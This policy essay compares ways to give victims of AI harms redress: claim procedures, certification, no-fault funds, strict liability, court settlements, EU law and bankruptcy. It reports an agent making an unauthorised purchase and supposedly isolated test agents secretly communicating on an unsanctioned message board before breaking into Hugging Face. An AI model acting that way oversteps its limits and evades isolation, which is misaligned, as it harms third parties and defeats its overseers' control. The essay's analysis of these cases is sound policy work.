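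A procedure can meet most of the eight criteria on paper and still lose claimants. A person has to notice the harm and learn that AI was involved, find the right place to complain, gather evidence, and then respond to the decision. Many people never get past the first step. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that rejected more than 200 qualified job applicants because of their age. Each rejection looked ordinary to the applicant, and the pattern was visible only across all of them.

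Claimants who do complain may meet resistance. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 disputes and found that organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted ways to complain, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or made small concessions to gain time. The sample favours well-documented, high-profile disputes, so it does not show how common these tactics are. The paper also suggests that claimants have more to do after a win, and it advises campaigners to treat getting a promised change carried out as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. Europe's dispute settlement bodies have had a similar problem with platforms that ignored their rulings.

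### Five cases, four questions

The table below compares five kinds of harm. The answers are analysis, reasoned from the facts of each case, and are not research findings.

| Case | Can both sides check the facts? | Is the decision-maker neutral? | Can the remedy undo the harm? | How easily can someone fake a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful account ban | Mostly, if the company shows the user what it flagged | No, but little money is at stake | Largely, if it comes quickly | Easily, but the account's records expose many lies |
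| An agent's mistaken purchase | Yes, if the agent's log is available | Partly, since a bank usually decides | Yes, through a refund | Easily without the log |
| Defamatory answer | Only in part | No, if the AI company decides | Only for future answers | Fairly easily |
| Death after chatbot conversations | Only if the company discloses the logs | No, if the AI company decides | No | With difficulty, though the cause is open to dispute |
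| Break-in by a company's agents | Each side holds part of the record | No, if the AI company decides | In part | With difficulty |

Suppose a company closes a translator's chatbot account after its software flags a poisoning scene in a crime novel she is translating for a client. She could clear this up quickly if the company showed her what it had flagged. Her main loss is working time, so reopening the account within two days would repair most of the damage, but after two months it might be too late to keep her clients. An internal appeal suits this case if somebody other than the first reviewer decides it. Although the company loses little by admitting the mistake, it has little incentive to attend to one subscriber among millions. Random audits of rejected appeals would help, as would outside review for people who depend on their accounts for a living.

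In February 2025 OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of the reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission. Fowler had logged the agent into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that OpenAI had built safeguards against such purchases.

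Card networks already let a customer's bank reverse a bad charge and let the merchant contest the reversal, but this procedure is poorly suited to an AI agent's mistakes. US law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but its definition of unauthorised use excludes charges by someone with apparent authority to use the card and charges that benefited the cardholder. A bank could argue that Fowler gave the agent authority by logging it in, and that he benefited if he kept the eggs. Debit-card rules are harsher in one respect, because if a customer gives someone their card details, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. Both sets of rules were written for people, and it is unclear how they apply to software.

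Under Visa's rules, a merchant can answer some fraud claims by showing that the disputed order matches two earlier undisputed ones on details such as the customer's account, delivery address and device. An agent working in the customer's own browser would produce matching details even if the customer never approved the order, so an honest complaint could fail. If the complaint succeeded, the merchant would lose the money despite having only filled an order. The ordinary procedure includes the customer, the merchant and their banks, but not the company whose agent made the mistake.

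Better records would resolve many of these disputes. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard introduced payment credentials for agents, which can carry limits set by the cardholder. If Fowler's credential had required his approval for every purchase, the bank could have checked whether he gave it. The bank could also use that record to identify a customer who approved a purchase, regretted it, and blamed the agent. When the agent's log shows that it exceeded its instructions, a sensible rule would refund the customer, let the merchant keep the payment, and charge the agent's maker. Because the maker controls the log, a missing log should count against the maker.

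The outcome of a lawsuit over a larger loss could depend on where the customer lives. Suppose an agent wrongly spends $10,000, and a court finds the customer and the developer equally at fault. According to Haykel's breakdown, 12 states reduce damages in proportion to the customer's fault, and 23 others do so until the customer's share reaches 51 per cent. The customer would get $5,000 in those 35 states. Ten states bar recovery at 50 per cent, so the customer would get nothing there. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a customer who was even 1 per cent at fault would get nothing.

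In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused the discount, and in 2024 a public tribunal in British Columbia held it responsible for what its chatbot had told him. Unlike the solar contractor in the defamation example, Moffatt had received the answer himself and knew what it had cost him.

Within days, the company can stop its chatbot from repeating the accusation against the contractor. It should do so while it checks his evidence, and restore any accurate statements if that evidence turns out to be false. Someone outside the company should decide his claim for lost income. An independent expert could ask the company how many people in Minnesota received the accusation, without learning who they were, and estimate the loss from that number.

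A company's internal procedure should not rule on whether its chatbot contributed to a child's death. The company would be deciding whether it was to blame for something no payment can undo, on evidence the family cannot see. Before any ruling, it could still preserve every conversation, give the family a complete copy, name a person they can call, and pay for counselling without asking them to sign away their claims. A court or an independent tribunal, with medical experts and the power to compel disclosure, would decide causation.

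In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face could not inspect the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI could not inspect Hugging Face's servers. An outside investigator with access to OpenAI's records was therefore more useful than an appeals form would have been.

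Two companies with lawyers can negotiate over repair costs or sue. People who rely on the attacked service may also have suffered losses, and they have no contract with the attacker. The public also has an interest that a private settlement would not protect. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

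### Who decides, who pays and who can still sue

Most reform proposals begin with the law instead of a complaints form. They differ most in what happens to the victim's right to sue.

| Option | Who decides | Who pays the victim | Right to sue the AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification (Ball) | Private regulators, licensed by government, decide who qualifies for protection | The person who misused the AI, if anyone finds them | Lost for customers' misuse, unless the company was grossly negligent, reckless or deceitful |
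| No-fault compensation (Haykel, Tran) | A fund's administrators | Industry or the state | Depends on the design |
| Strict liability (Future of Life Institute) | Courts | The model's developers | Extended, for catastrophic harm only |
| Court-supervised settlement | An administrator under a judge | The defendant | Given up for the settled claims, unless the person opts out |
| EU AI Act complaints | Public authorities | Nobody | Unchanged |
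| EU Product Liability Directive | National courts | The manufacturer | Kept, and contracts cannot remove it |

### Certification in return for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers. Developers could choose to join one and undergo yearly audits. In return, nobody could sue them in tort, the branch of law that covers most injuries, for harm caused by customers' misuse of their models. They could still be sued for harm from their own internal use, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and under consumer and civil rights statutes.

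Ball compares AI with the telephone network, since victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Ball argues that because intelligence plays a part in nearly everything people do, a developer liable for all foreseeable misuse would be liable for most of civilisation's wrongs. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about 50 per cent of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85 per cent in the US vaccine injury programme.

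Those figures support a compensation programme, however, and Ball's proposal does not include one. Someone defrauded with a certified model would have to find and sue the fraudster. The copyright safe harbour at least requires a host to act when someone complains. Ball's protection depends on preventing harm, and victims would have nobody to complain to when prevention fails.

Haykel also warns that private regulators who need clients may compete by being lenient, and that officials may not know enough to notice. Ball proposes revoking a lax regulator's licence, which would remove protection from every company it had certified. That gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient regulator, but it could also make the government reluctant to act, because one revocation would expose careful companies along with careless ones.

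Narrower liability protection for developers would leave more people with a remedy. Haykel suggests shielding developers only from claims by their own customers, who at least agreed to a contract, and letting strangers sue. A traveller could then still sue if someone else's AI agent cancelled their booking. Lawmakers could also protect only developers that join a compensation fund.

### Compensation without proof of fault

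In a no-fault scheme, a claimant only has to show that a covered harm occurred. One such scheme, the US vaccine injury programme, has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) points to the funds for victims of the September 11 attacks and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which ran alongside the courts.

A fund would suit Fowler's eggs or the traveller's booking, where the agent clearly caused the loss and the expensive question is whose fault it was. Haykel suggests starting with narrow pilots, such as one for unauthorised transactions by financial agents. A fund would do less for the boy's family, because it would remove the question of fault but leave the harder one of whether the chatbot caused his death. The administrators could set rules for when to presume that a chatbot caused a death, but under a generous rule the fund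 would pay for deaths that had nothing to do with a chatbot, and under a strict one it would refuse families with good claims.

Voluntary membership could make the fund collapse. Suppose three developers expect to cause $1 million, $3 million and $8 million of harm a year, and each pays an equal $4 million. The safest saves money by leaving. The other two must then pay $5.5 million each, so the middle one leaves too, and the most dangerous developer has to insure itself. Compulsory membership prevents this, as do contributions based on risk. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes using agents' interaction logs to set prices, and charging less for systems with better safeguards. But nobody has much data yet on how often AI agents cause losses, so early prices would be guesses.

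A fund can also make companies careless. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would prevent $5 million of harm. A company that pays for its own harm would save $3 million by buying the safeguard. If ten companies share the cost of all harm equally, the safeguard saves the company only $500,000, so it has no financial reason to buy it. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund deals with this by paying victims when the responsible party can't or won't, and then pursuing that party for the money. This gives up some of the savings of a no-fault scheme, because responsibility still has to be settled, but victims don't have to wait for that to be paid.

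*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes that the state pay compensation only for harm from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision with some rules relaxed. Tran reasons that a government that designs and supervises the experiment shares responsibility for its risks, but leaves open whether the scheme would replace lawsuits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) identifies the main problem with public funding, which is that taxpayers would bear the losses while companies kept the profits. This objection is weaker for sandboxes than for products on general sale, since few scholars support a fully state-funded scheme unless the government helped create the risk.

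### Strict liability for catastrophes

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares AI development with blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law already applies strict liability to uncommon activities that can create large risks even when people take care.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) turns this idea into a model bill. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would be liable if a model caused at least one of the following, in a single event or over any 12 months:

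- the deaths of 100 or more people
- serious injury to 500 or more
- $1 billion or more in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The bill would let victims sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury. It would bar forced arbitration and liability waivers, so developers could not use a clause like the one in OpenAI's terms to send these cases to a private arbitrator. Each developer in the chain would be liable to the victim for the whole loss, so the victim would not have to work out whose contribution mattered most. The developers would then divide the loss among themselves.

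Almost nobody in the five cases could use the bill, because a single death, a false accusation or a bad purchase is far below its thresholds. The 12-month rule might help if a hundred families could each link a death to the same model, but every family would need to know about the others and would still have to prove causation. The bill would leave these victims' existing claims in place, but they would not benefit from its ban on forced arbitration, which would probably matter more to them than strict liability.

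Weil's analogy is also open to question, because the rule it relies on covers uncommon activities and more than a billion people use AI. Only a few companies develop the largest models, though. Ball objects that developers who publish their models for anyone to download could never control misuse as well as those who keep them private, so heavy liability might end open publication. The model bill would take some of that risk by holding such developers liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release.

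### Claims processing under a judge

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over its downloading of millions of pirated books shows how a very large claims procedure can work. Federal judge William Alsup at first declined to approve the deal in September 2025 and asked the lawyers for a final list of the books and a clearer claims process. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

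Authors could search the list for their titles and file a claim with an administrator. The settlement paid about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, before lawyers' fees, and by default the author and publisher of most trade books split the payment evenly. No author had to prove a loss or show that Anthropic's models had used a particular book. In exchange, the settlement ended claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed works, but not claims over its models' future output.

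The judge could refuse a procedure that worked badly for claimants, a check that Content ID and most company procedures lack. There was also enough money at stake to justify the effort.

However, hardly any other AI harm has the features that made the settlement possible. At the maximum damages for wilful infringement, Anthropic could in theory have owed $72 billion for the listed books. The facts were nearly identical for every claimant, and the list of books came from the files. People defamed by a chatbot would each face a different accusation and suffer a different loss, and they would have no fixed damages with which to threaten the company. Even some authors were excluded, because the list left out books without a timely US copyright registration, and authors received nothing for most of the pirated copies.

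### Complaint rights and product liability in Europe

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets anyone who believes a company has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. A rejected job applicant could ask the employer what part the software played. This helps with the first obstacle to redress, because applicants like those iTutorGroup rejected might otherwise never suspect the software.

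*Between Niti and Nyaya* offers a useful test of such rights, asking who is affected, what harm the authorities track, where a person can complain and who has the power to correct the harm. Article 85 gives people somewhere to complain, and the authority must take a complaint into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to compensation or to a ruling on their own case. Article 86 would not give the solar contractor's European equivalent a right to an explanation, because a chatbot that answers questions about contractors is not normally one of the listed high-risk systems.

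The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Dispute settlement bodies under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act can also rule against a company that doesn't respond, but under the directive a court can enforce the judgment.

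The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data files. It would help a bereaved family in Lyon, but it excludes purely financial losses and companies' own losses, such as the contractor's missing customers, Fowler's $31.43 and Hugging Face's repair bill. A companion proposal would have eased the burden of proof in other AI cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025. The disclosure rule also requires courts to protect trade secrets, and it is hard to predict how they will weigh disclosure against secrecy when the secret is the model itself.

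### When the company cannot pay

Every option that relies on the developer to pay depends on the developer still having money. Character.AI was once worth more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

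When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, most lawsuits against it are paused. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the case are generally paid before people with injury claims, and a buyer can usually take the business free of its old debts. In a hypothetical case where $20 million of the sale price remained for $200 million in claims, each claimant would get ten cents on the dollar, and the chatbot would keep running under its new owner.

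Bankruptcy can also put evidence at risk. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Character.AI later said it would not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18. That protects children's privacy, but a family would need those conversations to prove a claim and may lose its case if the old company deletes them. A court could have an independent custodian hold the logs and release a child's conversations only to the family or under a court order.

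Several arrangements could make payment safer.

- *Insurance.* *Acting with AI* reports that insurers have begun to sell AI-specific cover, and that ordinary policies may already respond to some chatbot claims. But insurers can exclude risks they cannot price, and every policy has a limit.
- *Money set aside.* A company could deposit funds with an independent trustee before it launches a product, much as Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. This works even if the company fails, but it is expensive for start-ups.
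- *An industry fund.* The oil spill model pays the victim first and then pursues the company. If the company is bankrupt, other contributors absorb the loss.
- *Shared liability.* Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damages, partly so that they will monitor one another. Each firm would then have a reason to care about a reckless competitor, but careful firms would pay for mistakes that they may have had no power to stop.

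When a company pays a settlement in instalments, claimants may lose money if it fails before the last payment. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement with authors over about two years. The risk was modest for a company of Anthropic's size, but it would be greater for a smaller developer.

### What the options share and where they conflict

Several safeguards would help under every option. Companies need to keep the relevant logs from the moment someone reports a harm, since a fund, a court and an internal reviewer would all depend on them. Someone outside the company should decide any contested claim that the company would have to pay. People who don't use the product should be able to complain without an account. Haykel notes that public incident reports would help a fund set its prices and help courts work out what reasonable care looks like. Regulators could use the same reports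 to notice patterns that no single victim could see.

The proposals differ on who should bear the loss when a customer misuses a model. Ball would protect a certified developer, while the Future of Life Institute would make it pay if the harm were catastrophic. The two could be partly combined, because Ball would accept ending full protection at a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Developers would then be protected from smaller claims, and strict liability would begin at $1 billion. This compromise would help victims of disasters more than someone who lost $5,000 to fraud, unless a fund covered the smaller losses.

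A company will contribute more willingly to a fund if accepting a payment ends the victim's right to sue, but a family that needs money for a funeral may then give up a strong claim before it has seen the chat logs. No-fault car insurance compromises by paying for ordinary injuries and leaving severe ones to the courts. An AI fund could pay urgent expenses without requiring victims to waive their right to sue, and ask for a waiver only after the company had disclosed its records.

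If plaintiffs can read a company's incident reports, the company has a reason to write fewer of them. Lawmakers could keep the reports out of court, as is done with some safety investigations, but victims would then lose some of the best evidence of what the company knew. Requiring companies to report specific events, such as an agent leaving its test environment, would at least give them less choice about what to write down.

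Paying claims quickly makes it harder to catch false ones. A fund that pays $30 refunds without checking will attract false claims, though a fraud ring would need thousands of them to make it worthwhile, and an AI agent's log can expose many of them with little effort. A large death claim deserves months of investigation. Matching the amount of checking to the size of the payment is reasonable for monetary claims, but it doesn't work for requests to suppress a chatbot's answer, which involve no payment.
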